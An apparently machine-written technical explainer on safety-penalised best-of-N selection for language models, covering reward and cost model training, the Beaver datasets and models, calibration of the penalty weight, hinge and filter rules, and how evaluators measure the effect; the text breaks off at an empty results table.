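# Choosing an evaluator for safety trade-offs in best-of-N selection

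## Best-of-N selection with a safety penalty, and what an evaluator measures

Best-of-N selection is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. A system samples N responses to one prompt, scores each one, and returns the response with the highest score. The scoring rule can reward helpfulness alone, or it can also subtract a penalty for harm. If it includes a penalty, someone has to choose the penalty's weight and then measure how it changed the answers.

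*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) includes an example question about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. Alpaca-7B, a small open language model, answered with advice on distracting the staff. After fine-tuning for safety, it answered that stealing is illegal and can have serious consequences. Suppose a system draws four responses to this question. The scores here are invented to show the arithmetic.

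| Response | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a step-by-step plan | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | −9.0 |
| B: a few vague tips | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| C: a refusal that explains the legal risk and mentions food banks | 1.0 | −4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| D: a bare refusal | −1.0 | −6.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 11.0 |

The four responses form the candidate pool. The reward is a helpfulness score from a network called the reward model. The cost is a harmfulness score from a similar network, the cost model, with higher scores for more harmful text. The selector picks the response with the highest value of "reward minus λ times cost", where λ is the penalty weight. With no penalty, it returns the plan for shoplifting. At λ = 0.5 it returns the refusal that mentions food banks, and at λ = 2 it returns the bare refusal, which has a slightly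 lower cost score but is much less useful to someone who is hungry.

In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to pools of 20 responses. They choose λ so that the average cost of the returned responses stays within a budget, τ, which they set at −4 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B. Whether −4 is a strict budget, or a safety standard at all, depends on how the cost model's scale was set.

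### How the two models learn their scores

Nobody gives the reward model a list of correct scores to imitate. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and say which is more helpful, and the training procedure has to turn thousands of such choices into numbers. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring response a to response b, for prompt x, is

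σ(R(x, a) − R(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A lead of zero gives a probability of 50%, a lead of one gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the network until the choices that annotators made look as probable as possible. For a pair in which the annotator preferred a, the loss is

loss = −log σ(R(x, a) − R(x, b)),

and training minimises its average over all pairs.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains its reward model this way. The method fine-tunes a language model to be as helpful as possible while limiting harm, which is scored by a second model, the cost model. The cost model is trained on a separate set of comparisons in which annotators say which response is more harmful. The paper illustrates the need for two sets with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. The fuller answer is more helpful, but the refusal is more harmless. If annotators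 had to give one overall verdict, each would weigh helpfulness against harm in their own way, and there would be no separate scores for λ to weigh.

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt doesn't change those differences, so it doesn't change the loss. In general, if R(x, y) fits the comparisons, then R(x, y) + b(x) fits them equally well for any function b of the prompt alone. The same holds for a cost model that learns only from comparisons.

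Adding a constant b to every cost in a pool doesn't change which response is selected, because it lowers every candidate's score by λb. But it does shift the average cost over many prompts by the average of b, so one cost model can put the average cost of the returned responses under a budget of −4 while another that fits the human choices exactly as well puts it over. Costs also can't be compared between prompts, so a cost of 2 on one prompt need not be worse than a cost of 1 on another.

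The cost model can still measure the difference in average cost between two values of λ, which is the quantity that matters most for judging λ. If we measure average cost at λ = 0 and λ = 0.5 on the same prompts, the per-prompt offset b(x) enters both averages and cancels when we subtract them. A cost model with an arbitrary zero can therefore show how much changing λ shifted the responses' average cost, but not whether the resulting responses are safe.

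Real networks share their weights across all prompts, so something in training must fix the constant, but it needn't have anything to do with safety. Dai and colleagues, for example, add a small penalty on the square of the scores in their second and third rounds of training. In a model that learned from comparisons alone, such a penalty would be smallest when the scores for each prompt average zero. Six harmless answers to one prompt would then have the same average score as six dreadful answers to another.

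### What the zero of a cost means

Safe RLHF fixes the zero with a second kind of label. Besides comparing responses, annotators mark each one on its own as harmful (s = +1) or harmless (s = −1). For a pair in which a is the more harmful response, the loss becomes

loss = −log σ(C(x, a) − C(x, b)) − log σ(s(a) · C(x, a)) − log σ(s(b) · C(x, b)).

The first term is the old ranking term. The other two are small when harmful responses have positive costs and harmless ones have negative costs. Adding a constant to all the scores now changes the loss. For example, adding 3 to a harmless response's cost of −2 raises it to +1 and increases its contribution to the loss from 0.13 to 1.31.

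Dai and colleagues interpret the new terms by introducing an imaginary response that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. Each label is then one more Bradley-Terry comparison, between the real response and the imaginary one, and σ(C) is the modelled probability that the real response is the more harmful of the two. A cost of −4 corresponds to a probability of about 2%, and a cost of 0.8 to about 69%.

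Some evidence suggests that a cost of zero separates safe from unsafe responses where people would. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) had annotators grade responses for safety, counting grades of 3 and below as unsafe. They found that, on average, a cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4. For single responses, Dai and colleagues report that the sign of their general-purpose cost model's output matched the human label in 85.83% of test cases, so it was wrong for about one response in seven.

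Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the loss itself is at fault. A prompt with k responses has k(k−1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, and they argue that the comparisons outweigh the labels. If a harmless response keeps losing to even more harmless ones, its score would drift above zero, and they construct an example with five responses where this happens.

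The argument depends on how often the loss counts each label. In the loss that Dai and colleagues print, every pair adds one ranking term and two label terms, so a response's label counts once for each comparison it appears in. Under that weighting, ranking pressure alone can't cause the drift. If the highest-scoring harmless response in a pool has a positive cost, each comparison with another harmless response pulls that cost up with a gradient of at most one half, and the matching label term pushes it down with a gradient of more than one half. The objection is stronger against an implementation that counts each label only once, so the code is worth checking.

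Pandit and colleagues also give examples, which hold whatever the explanation. In one, a response tells a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith. Annotators called it safe, but the Safe RLHF cost model scored it 0.80, on the unsafe side. Pandit and colleagues suspect that the model reacts more to alarming words than to meaning. A handful of chosen examples can't show how common this error is, but it is the kind that would count toward the one in seven.

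Pandit and colleagues propose dropping the comparisons and training the cost model only on safe and unsafe labels. This gives a clear zero but discards the information about which of two harmful responses is worse, and an earlier experiment suggests that this information is useful. In the BeaverTails work, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B with a cost built from rankings and labels, and again with a cost built from 14 yes-or-no classifiers. With GPT-4 as the judge, the first version beat the original model on harmlessness in 82.57% of comparisons and the better of the two classifier versions in 64.50%. The experiment doesn't settle the question, because Pandit and colleagues propose a single classifier rather than 14.

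Even if a cost of zero correctly separates harmless responses from harmful ones, an average cost below zero doesn't mean that every response is harmless. For example, nine responses with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of +5 average −4, but the one with a cost of +5 is harmful. Dai and colleagues first write their constraint for every possible response, then relax it to an average because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee the strict version.

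Chittepu and colleagues describe the training of both their models as standard Bradley-Terry and mention no sign term, although they build on the Safe RLHF code. If the term was included, a budget of −4 requires responses to be, on average, well inside the harmless range, and a budget of 0.8 allows an average on the harmful side of the boundary. If it wasn't, the budgets can only be interpreted relative to the starting model's average cost. They did choose the budgets on that basis, since Llama began with a low average cost and Qwen needed a looser limit. Anyone who publishes a cost budget should also say which loss was used to train the cost model.

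### The data and the public Beaver models

Much of the work in this area uses two datasets from the same group at Peking University. BeaverTails, the older one, contains questions that people wrote to provoke harmful answers, along with Alpaca-7B's answers. Annotators first checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm and labeled it safe only if it was free of risk in all of them. They then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, under a rule that every harmless answer ranks above every harmful one.

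BeaverTails contains 333,963 labelled question-answer pairs, but only 99,734 are distinct, because each received 3.34 annotations on average. It also contains 361,903 comparisons for helpfulness and the same number for harmlessness. Annotators agreed 81.68% of the time on the safety label, 62.39% on which answer was more helpful, and 60.91% on which was more harmless. Random choices would agree about 50% of the time on each. People seem to agree fairly well on whether an answer is harmful but much less on which of two answers is more harmful, and a cost model has to learn from both kinds of judgment.

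Its successor, PKU-SafeRLHF, contains 265,000 question-answer pairs from 44,600 prompts, most of them machine-written, with 19 harm categories, three grades of severity and 166,800 preference annotations. Humans and an AI system labelled the data jointly, which Ji and colleagues say improved consistency. Some of the annotations are single overall preferences, so that researchers can compare the two styles of labelling. The cost loss printed in the paper could mislead implementers because it contains the two label terms but omits the ranking term, though the surrounding text describes both.

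The group has also released trained models under the name Beaver. Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of annotation and fine-tuning, then trained a "unified" reward model and a unified cost model on balanced data from all three rounds to judge new systems by one consistent standard. The unified reward model matched annotators' preferences in 73.95% of held-out comparisons, and the unified cost model matched their judgments of which response was more harmful in 70.44%.

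The annotators often disagreed with each other, which limits how high those figures could be. In the first round, they agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of safety comparisons (against 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference). If every annotator departs from the common view equally often on every pair, the helpfulness and safety rates imply that each annotator follows it about four times in five. A perfect model of the common view would then match one annotator's choices about 80% of the time. So the unified models are perhaps six to nine points below what the labels allow, and the rest of their error comes from human disagreement.

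PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model*, the public download page for the unified cost model, lists 6.61 billion parameters, a non-commercial licence, and PKU-SafeRLHF as the training data. Its one example, a greeting with a polite reply, scores −7.66. The model computes a score after every token, but only the last one counts. In the example, the running score is +0.83 near the start, so truncating the text changes the result. The training configuration capped inputs at 512 tokens, so scores for much longer answers are extrapolations.

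PKU-Alignment publishes the matching reward model, the code, and two earlier cost models, *beaver-7b-v1.0-cost* and *beaver-7b-v2.0-cost*. The first-round cost model got the sign right in 95.62% of test cases and the second-round one in 84.54%, so "the Beaver cost model" is too vague to identify which model somebody used.

Other researchers have treated models of this family as ground truth. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) takes public reward and cost models trained on BeaverTails, calls them oracles, and uses them to relabel 10,000 examples. It then trains new models on the relabeled examples and evaluates them with the same oracles. This is fair within the experiment, where the oracles' judgments are correct by definition, but it doesn't show whether people would agree with those judgments.

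### Choosing a response and measuring it

The selector compares the candidates for one prompt before the user sees any of them, and only its top choice matters. The evaluator scores the responses that the system returned, and its scores have to be comparable across prompts and across values of λ. The same pair of models can fill both roles, but the measurement is then partly circular, since a selector that penalises a cost more heavily will tend to return responses that score lower on that cost. Chittepu and colleagues train their own reward and cost models for selection and use different models for evaluation, namely the unified Beaver models and GPT-4o-mini, a general language model from OpenAI.

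The four kinds of evaluator in use would assess the grocery-store example differently. A learned reward or cost model returns an unbounded score, so its score would change at both steps, from the plan to the informative refusal and from there to the bare refusal. A language-model judge is a general model instructed to rate or compare responses. GPT-4o-mini, for example, rated helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10. The judge's ratings at the second step would depend on whether it treats the bare refusal as safer or simply as worse.

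A safety classifier labels text as safe or unsafe. It would miss the second step entirely because both refusals are safe. It should catch the first step but may not. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test data, Meta's Llama Guard 2 caught 87% of the unsafe pairs, while OpenAI's Moderation API caught 5%.

The fourth kind of evaluator is people, and the other three are substitutes for them. People can label responses or compare them. For example, Dai and colleagues' annotators labeled 53.08% of the original Alpaca-7B's answers as harmful, and 2.45% after three rounds of training. Human evaluators are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another at the rates given above.

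The choice of evaluator may not matter much when answers are easy to judge. Ji and colleagues put 140 provocative questions to four language models and had a classifier, GPT-4 and human annotators judge the answers. The three agreed closely on the two models that mostly gave safe answers and noticeably less on the two that often did not. A safety penalty in best-of-N selection matters only when the pool contains both safe and unsafe answers, which is the harder case. In Chittepu and colleagues' experiment, the Beaver models and GPT-4o-mini disagreed about how large an effect λ had. Which of the four kinds of evaluator, then, accurately measures the effect of changing λ?

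## How the penalty weight changes which response is selected

Increasing the penalty weight λ can leave every returned response unchanged, in which case an evaluator that finds no difference is right. It therefore helps to check whether the responses changed before concluding that the evaluator missed an effect.

Consider a pool of four invented candidates for one prompt.

| Candidate | Reward | Cost | Score at weight λ |
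|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 − 2λ |
| B | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| C | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 + 0.5λ |
| D, a refusal | 0.5 | −3.0 | 0.5 + 3λ |

Each candidate's score is linear in λ, and the selector returns the candidate with the highest score. At λ = 0, that is A. A's score falls as λ grows and equals B's at λ = 0.4. B then has the highest score until about λ = 0.57, where D's rising score passes it, and D has the highest score for all larger λ.

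The switching point between any two candidates i and j is

λ = (r(i) − r(j)) / (c(i) − c(j)),

which is the reward given up per unit of cost avoided. Moving from A to B gives up 0.8 of reward and avoids 2.0 of cost, a rate of 0.4. Moving from B to D gives up 1.7 and avoids 3.0, a rate of about 0.57. So λ is an exchange rate, and the selector accepts a swap when the rate is below λ.

The selected response stays the same between switching points. The selector returns A at λ = 0.1 and at λ = 0.39, then B at λ = 0.41. Plots of average cost against λ usually look smooth only because they average over many prompts whose pools switch at different values. Above 0.57, raising λ does not change the selection for this prompt, because D already has the lowest cost in the pool. If a pool's most helpful response were also its least harmful, raising λ from zero would never change the selection.

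C is never selected, even though no other candidate is both more helpful and less harmful. It beats D only below λ = 0.4, where A scores higher than both, and it beats B only above λ = 1.4, where D scores far higher. Plotting the candidates with cost on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis shows why. A weighted score can only pick points on the upper edge of their convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around them. That edge runs from D through B to A. At C's cost of −0.5, the edge is at a reward of 1.92, and C has only 1.5.

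Losing C matters if the cost budget applies to each response, but not if it applies to the average. With an average budget, a system could return B five times and D once over six similar prompts, for an average cost of −0.5 and an average reward of 1.92. With a per-response budget of, say, −0.25, C is the most helpful candidate that meets the limit, but no value of λ will select it.

One regularity holds for every pool. Suppose the selector returns y at weight λ and y′ at a larger weight λ′. Each response was at least as good as the other at its own weight, so

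r(y) − λc(y) ≥ r(y′) − λc(y′) and r(y′) − λ′c(y′) ≥ r(y) − λ′c(y).

Adding the two lines gives (λ′ − λ)(c(y) − c(y′)) ≥ 0, so the cost of the returned response can't rise as λ rises. By the first line, its reward can't rise either. But this is only true of the scores the selector used. Another evaluator's average scores for the same responses may rise, fall or stay the same.

### From a cost budget to a weight

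Nobody knows in advance which λ will produce a given average cost. Chittepu and colleagues call their method of finding it Lagrangian Reward Augmentation, or LARA. They begin with the constrained problem from Safe RLHF. Among all possible distributions π over responses, find the one that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ.

E is an average over prompts and over responses drawn from π, and π_ref is the base model. The KL divergence measures how much π differs from the base model, and is zero when the two are identical. The constant β sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given divergence.

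To remove the constraint, charge a price λ for every unit by which the cost exceeds the budget. This gives the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = E[r(x, y) − λc(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λτ.

For a fixed λ, the distribution that maximises L has a known form:

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β) / Z_λ(x),

where Z_λ(x) is the average of that exponential over the base model's responses and makes the probabilities sum to one. This "tilted" policy is the base model with its probabilities shifted toward responses with a high penalised score. The proof is short. For one prompt, and leaving out the constant λτ, any distribution q achieves exactly

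β · log Z_λ(x) − β · KL(q ‖ π_λ).

Only the second term depends on q, and it is at its best, zero, when q equals π_λ.

Putting π_λ back into the Lagrangian leaves a function of λ alone, called the dual:

g(λ) = β · E[log Z_λ(x)] + λτ.

A search over every possible distribution has become a search for one number, the λ ≥ 0 that minimises g. (The two problems have the same answer as long as some distribution meets the budget with room to spare.) The derivative has a simple meaning:

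g′(λ) = τ − (average cost under π_λ).

If the minimum is at some λ* > 0, the derivative there is zero, so the average cost equals the budget. The second derivative is the average within-prompt variance of the cost, divided by β, which is never negative. The average cost therefore never rises as λ grows, so binary search can find λ* by raising λ when the average cost is over the budget and lowering it when the cost is under. If the average cost is already within the budget at λ = 0, then λ* = 0.

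Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) had derived essentially the same dual for fine-tuning in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*. They require the new policy to be safer than the base model by a chosen margin, while LARA requires the policy's average cost to be under a fixed number. A cost model trained only on comparisons has an arbitrary zero, which cancels out of a margin but not out of a fixed limit such as −4. A margin is therefore the better choice when nobody has anchored that zero.

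A budget and a weight are two ways of specifying the same family of rules. *Steering Frozen LLMs*, a 2026 paper on routing prompts, explains that when a system chooses among a finite set of options, the term λτ is the same for every option and so can't affect the choice. The paper concludes that sweeping the budget traces the same trade-off curve as sweeping the weight. So no budget will make the selector return C.

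For the calibration, Chittepu and colleagues took 2,000 prompts from the BeaverTails training data and sampled K = 20 responses to each from the base model. (The paper uses N for both the number of prompts and the number of candidates.) They scored every response once with the reward and cost models and replaced the averages in g with averages over these samples. After that, the search needs no new text, so trying another budget takes very little extra computation.

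To be cautious, Chittepu and colleagues also bootstrap λ: they redraw the calibration prompts with replacement 10,000 times, compute λ for each redrawn set, and use the 97.5th percentile. This takes about two minutes. Their stated aim is to guard against deployment prompts that differ from the calibration prompts, but redrawing the same 2,000 prompts only measures how much λ varies with the chance selection of prompts. It can't show the effect of user questions on topics the calibration set doesn't cover. They call the step a heuristic and don't analyse it.

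Another option is to add a safety margin to the cost instead of to λ. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes a fine-tuning method that adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the measured average cost and requires the total to stay within the budget. This margin is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the budget. A margin on λ can change the cost a lot or hardly at all, depending on the value of λ it is added to.

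LARA also has a formal guarantee that, under some conditions, the estimated λ approaches the true λ* as the number of prompts and the number of responses per prompt, K, both grow. The bound is too loose to use in practice. If rewards and costs stay between −5 and 5, λ stays below 2, β is 10 and K is 20, the part of the bound that comes from using only 20 responses per prompt is about 248, but two average costs on that scale can't differ by more than 10. The theorem is a reason to expect the method to work with enough data, but it doesn't show that 20 responses per prompt are enough.

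### Where best-of-N departs from the theory

The derivation is exact for the tilted policy, which samples a response from the tilted probabilities, whereas best-of-N selects the highest-scoring response in the pool. The four-candidate pool shows a gap between the two, although Chittepu and colleagues say that the cost interpretation of λ* carries over directly to best-of-N. Let β = 1 and suppose the base model generates each of the four responses with probability 1/4.

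| λ | Average cost under the tilted policy | Cost of the highest-scoring response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 2.0 (A) |
| 0.5 | −0.35 | 0.0 (B) |
| 0.7 | −1.00 | −3.0 (D) |
| 2 | −2.91 | −3.0 (D) |

With a budget of −0.35, the calibration gives λ ≈ 0.5, and the selector returns B, which is over budget. With a budget of −1, it gives λ ≈ 0.7, and the selector returns the refusal, which is far under budget. Over thousands of prompts these errors partly cancel, but the derivation doesn't guarantee that they cancel completely.

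The size of the gap depends on β. When β is very small, almost all the tilted weight falls on the top one of the K saved responses, so the calibration in effect tunes best-of-K. When β is large, the tilted policy stays close to the base model and predicts best-of-N poorly. The paper doesn't report the β used for calibration, so readers can't tell which case applies.

N limits how far best-of-N can move from the base model, while the tilted policy has no such limit. Best-of-N can only return a response the base model has drawn, and the chance of drawing a particular response at least once in N tries is at most N times its base probability. So selection can't raise any response's probability more than N-fold, and the KL divergence from the base model is at most log N, or about 3.0 for N = 20.

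Chittepu and colleagues tell users to make N at least as large as the number of responses per prompt used in calibration. If someone calibrates with 20 responses and then deploys with N = 5, the pools will contain fewer low-cost options than they did in calibration, and best-of-N can't move as far from the base model. The λ that met the budget in calibration may then fail to meet it in deployment.

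This argument doesn't fully support "at least as large", though, because a larger N also changes the average cost and can increase it. When λ is small and the most helpful responses tend to be harmful, each extra candidate is another chance to find a response like A. Keeping the two numbers equal is safer, as in the experiments, where both were 20.

Best-of-N can also be calibrated more simply, without β. Raising λ never raises the cost of the returned response in any pool, so it never raises the average over pools either. Anyone who has saved the scores can therefore run the binary search for λ directly on the best-of-N responses. The average cost changes in steps and may not match the budget exactly, but with 2,000 pools the steps should be tiny.

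### The budget sweep for Llama

Chittepu and colleagues tested the calibration by varying the budget for Llama-3.2-3B with N = 20.

| Budget τ | Calibrated λ | Average cost of returned responses |
|---|---|---|
| −2.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | no feasible solution | – |

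These costs come from the cost model used to select the responses, which Chittepu and colleagues trained on BeaverTails comparisons, not from the unified Beaver cost model. The sweep therefore shows that the calibration controls the selecting model's costs as intended, but not whether people would find the responses at λ = 0.605 safer than those at λ = 0.

Average cost stayed within every feasible budget, usually by about 0.13. The paper counts this as success, and for safety it is. But the paper also states that any λ below λ* would break the constraint, which the sweep contradicts. At a budget of −3.5, the average cost was already within budget at λ = 0 (−3.503), but the calibration still returned 0.066. At a budget of −4, linear interpolation between the neighbouring rows suggests that λ ≈ 0.42 would have been enough. The cautious percentile or the gap between best-of-N and the tilted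 policy could explain why the calibrated λ was higher than necessary.

Raising λ quickly reaches diminishing returns. Going from λ = 0 to 0.605 lowered the average cost by 0.63, while a tenfold increase from 1.662 to 17.373 lowered it by only 0.14. By then the selector was returning the lowest-cost response, or something close to it, for nearly every prompt. Raising λ further won't meet a budget of −5, because even the lowest-cost candidates in pools of 20 average more than that. A larger N might, since the lowest cost among 100 draws will usually be lower than among 20.

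The table contains no rewards, but the exchange rate limits how much reward could have been lost. If the pools stay the same, each swap to a different response between λ = 0.605 and λ = 1.662 gives up 0.605 to 1.662 of reward per unit of cost avoided. The average cost fell by 0.245 over that range, so the average reward must have fallen by 0.15 to 0.41. The same calculation, done row by row, gives a loss of only 0.08 to 0.22 from λ = 0 to 0.605, and a loss of 0.24 to 2.5 for the last step, from 1.662 to 17.373. On the selector's own scales, the last part of the safety gain may therefore have required giving up far more reward than the first.

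We can also use these numbers to estimate how large an effect an evaluator has to detect. In the later comparison, Chittepu and colleagues used λ = 2.0 as the deliberately excessive setting for Llama. Since cost can't rise with λ, the average cost at 2.0 should be between −4.376 and −4.519 on prompts like those in the sweep. That is 0.25 to 0.39 below the cost at the calibrated setting, which is less than the change from λ = 0 to λ*.

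An average drop of 0.63 could mean that every response became slightly less harmful, or that one response in ten dropped by 6.3 and the rest stayed the same. Chittepu and colleagues don't report how many selections changed, although anyone with the saved scores could count them in minutes.

### Why a weight for one model doesn't suit another

The calibrated penalty weight was 0.6 for Llama-3.2-3B and 2.0 for Qwen-2.5-3B. The two weights aren't comparable, so the difference doesn't mean that Qwen needs three times as much caution. A weight of 2.0 counted as excessive for Llama, while the excessive setting for Qwen was 3.0.

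The effect of a given λ depends partly on the units of the reward and cost scores. If every cost is halved, or every reward is doubled, the selector needs twice the λ to make the same choices. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) gives an example from reinforcement learning outside language models. An agent had to explore a grid while avoiding holes, and when the cost of falling into a hole was lowered, it took a larger penalty weight to get similar behaviour. Bradley-Terry training fixes the scale of a score only through how predictable the annotators' choices are, so two reward models trained on different data, or from different starting networks, can easily have different scales.

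Candidate pools also differ between base models, and a model that produces good low-cost answers needs only a small λ. Suppose another base model writes refusals that explain themselves and suggest an alternative, so that D has a reward of 1.5 instead of 0.5. The selector then switches from A to D at λ = 0.3 without ever returning B. Reaching a cost of −3 takes a λ of 0.3 with this model and 0.57 with the original one, although the costs and the scoring models are identical.

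The budgets differed too. Qwen's looser budget would by itself lower λ*, but its higher starting cost would raise it. Chittepu and colleagues report no experiment that separates these causes. In practice, λ has to be recalibrated whenever the base model, the reward model, the cost model or the budget changes, and a published λ means little unless all four are reported with it.

### Hinge penalties and hard filters

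The linear penalty weights every unit of cost equally. It lowers the score of a harmful response, but it can also make a bare refusal score higher than an equally safe and more useful answer, as in the grocery-store example. A threshold is the obvious remedy for this.

Pandit and colleagues use a hinge penalty in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. Their best-of-N rule returns the candidate with the highest value of

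r(x, y) − λ · max(0, c(x, y) − d),

where d is the safety threshold. Below d there is no penalty, so reward alone decides. Above d the penalty grows in proportion to the excess.

A hard filter discards every candidate above the threshold and returns the highest-reward candidate that remains. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) call this constrained best-of-N in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, and their version abstains when no candidate passes. A hinge penalty with a very large λ selects the same response as the filter whenever a candidate passes. When none does, the hinge penalty returns the candidate closest to the threshold, which may still be harmful.

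The next table applies the three rules to the same four candidates. In the last column, every cost is higher by 1.

| Rule | Threshold 0 | Threshold −0.25 | Threshold 0, all costs raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 0.5 | B | B | B |
| Linear, λ = 3 | D | D | D |
| Hinge, λ = 0.5 | B | B | B |
| Hinge, λ = 3 | B | C | D |
| Filter | B | C | D |

With a threshold of 0, the steep hinge and the filter both return B, while the equally steep linear penalty returns the refusal. With a threshold of −0.25, the hinge and the filter return C, which the linear penalty never returns. These are advantages for someone who wants every response to be safe enough but doesn't need any to be as safe as possible.

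In the last column, the added constant doesn't change which response the linear rule selects, but it pushes B and C over the threshold, so the filter and the steep hinge both select the refusal. These two rules therefore need a cost model whose zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe, learned from sign labels or taken from a safety classifier. If the model has learned only from comparisons, a threshold will be too strict on some prompts and too lenient on others. The offset affects the linear rule only through the calibration of λ.

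Small scoring errors near the threshold also affect the rules differently. If the threshold is 0 and the cost model scores a response at +0.2 when its true cost is −0.1, then at λ = 0.5 the linear rule subtracts 0.15 too much from the response's score and the hinge subtracts 0.1 too much. Either error may change the selection. The filter discards the response. At λ = 20, the hinge subtracts 4 points, which is more than the reward of any candidate in the pool, so a steep hinge is nearly as abrupt as a filter.

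Underestimating cost is worse for safety than overestimating it. If a harmful response's estimated cost falls below the threshold, the filter and the hinge disregard that cost and judge the response by reward alone. The linear rule still counts the cost, which puts the response at a disadvantage against candidates with much lower costs. Wachi and colleagues found that with one reward model, but not another, a filter returned unsafe responses more often as N grew.

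Pandit and colleagues guarantee that, with the hinge penalty, the returned response has a cost of at most d + ε if at least one candidate in the pool is within the threshold d, no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value, and λ is at least R_max/ε. As stated, this guarantee fails when rewards can be negative. For example, take d = 0, R_max = 1, ε = 1 and λ = 1. A safe candidate with a reward of −1 and a cost of 0 scores −1. An unsafe candidate with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1.5 scores −0.5, so it is selected even though its cost exceeds the guaranteed limit of 1. Doubling the required weight to 2R_max/ε fixes the proof.

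They also say that a Lagrangian method with a fixed weight doesn't give this kind of guarantee. But a linear penalty with the repaired weight has the same guarantee. If ŷ beats a candidate y whose cost is under the threshold d, then λ(c(ŷ) − c(y)) ≤ r(ŷ) − r(y) ≤ 2R_max, and so c(ŷ) ≤ d + 2R_max/λ. At such a weight, the two rules differ in helpfulness, because the linear one returns a refusal whenever it can. LARA doesn't provide the guarantee because it picks the smallest weight that meets the limit on average cost, and that weight, 0.6, is far too small to bound the cost of single responses. Under either rule, the guarantee applies to the cost model's score, which may be wrong.

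Pandit and colleagues tested best-of-N on 80 prompts with N = 10. They drew candidates from two models, one fine-tuned with Safe RLHF and the other with their own method. For each prompt, they used the hinge score to pick one response from each model, and a human expert judged the picks.

| Judged by the expert, out of 80 | Safe RLHF model | Certifiable Safe RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 49 | 76 |
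| Helpful | 76 | 73 |
| Safe and helpful | 44 | 73 |

This is good evidence that the second model wrote better candidates, but not that the hinge helps, because both columns use it. The left column shows that selection with a hinge can still return unsafe responses, since 31 of the 80 were unsafe. The pools for those 31 may have contained no safe candidate, or the cost model may have scored a harmful one as safe, but we can't tell which from the counts.

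Their training experiments come closer to comparing the penalties. They trained four models, one for each pairing of cost model and penalty, and tested them on JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 prompts designed to get around safety training. With the Safe RLHF cost model, replacing the Lagrangian penalty with the hinge raised the share of responses that people judged safe from 57.0% to 67.5%. With their own cost model, the share rose from 71.0% to 91.5%. The share judged both safe and helpful also rose, so the gain didn't come just from refusing more.

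The Lagrangian weight adapts during training while the hinge weight stays fixed at a high value, so the models differed in the strength of the penalty as well as its shape. Strength clearly affects the results. When Pandit and colleagues fixed the weight at 30, every response landed in the safe region, but many borderline-safe responses lost much of their reward, even though the hinge is supposed to leave safe responses alone. This probably happened because training applies the hinge to the average cost of a batch. While that average is over the threshold, training penalizes every response in the batch, including those already under the threshold.

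Best-of-N applies the hinge to each response separately, so it penalises a harmful response even when very safe responses would offset it in an average. This is stricter than applying the hinge to the average, so results from training may not carry over to selection. A direct test would take little work. It would apply the linear, hinge and filter rules to the same saved pools, match the rules on average reward, and have people label the responses on which the rules disagree.

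## Learned models and a language-model judge compared on the same responses

When Chittepu and colleagues raised λ, the unified Beaver models scored the best-of-N responses as less harmful and, eventually, less helpful. GPT-4o-mini's scores for the same responses barely changed as λ increased.

The experiment used 1,024 prompts from the BeaverTails test set for Llama-3.2-3B and 256 for Qwen-2.5-3B. Chittepu and colleagues set λ to zero, to the calibrated value (0.6 for Llama, 2.0 for Qwen) and to the excessive value (2.0 for Llama, 3.0 for Qwen).

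The comparison also includes responses from three fine-tuned models and three token-level methods. The first fine-tuned model is the SFT model, which was trained only to follow instructions and generates the candidates for best-of-N. The other two are versions of it trained with Safe RLHF and SafeDPO. A token-level method leaves the SFT model unchanged but steers it during writing by adding a score to the log-probability of each possible next token. ARGS gets that score by applying an ordinary reward model to the unfinished text. PARGS trains a reward model on partial responses, and CD-Q trains a network to predict the reward of the finished response. All three can use the penalised score, so λ applies to them too.

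The scoring protocol comes from Kim, Jang and colleagues' (2025) preprint introducing *SafeDPO*, a method that fine-tunes on preference pairs and safety labels without a reward or cost model. The average unified reward measures helpfulness, and the average unified cost, with its sign reversed, measures harmlessness. The judge receives a question and one answer, and gives its two ratings under separate instructions. The results for Llama were as follows.

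| Method | Unified Beaver models | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
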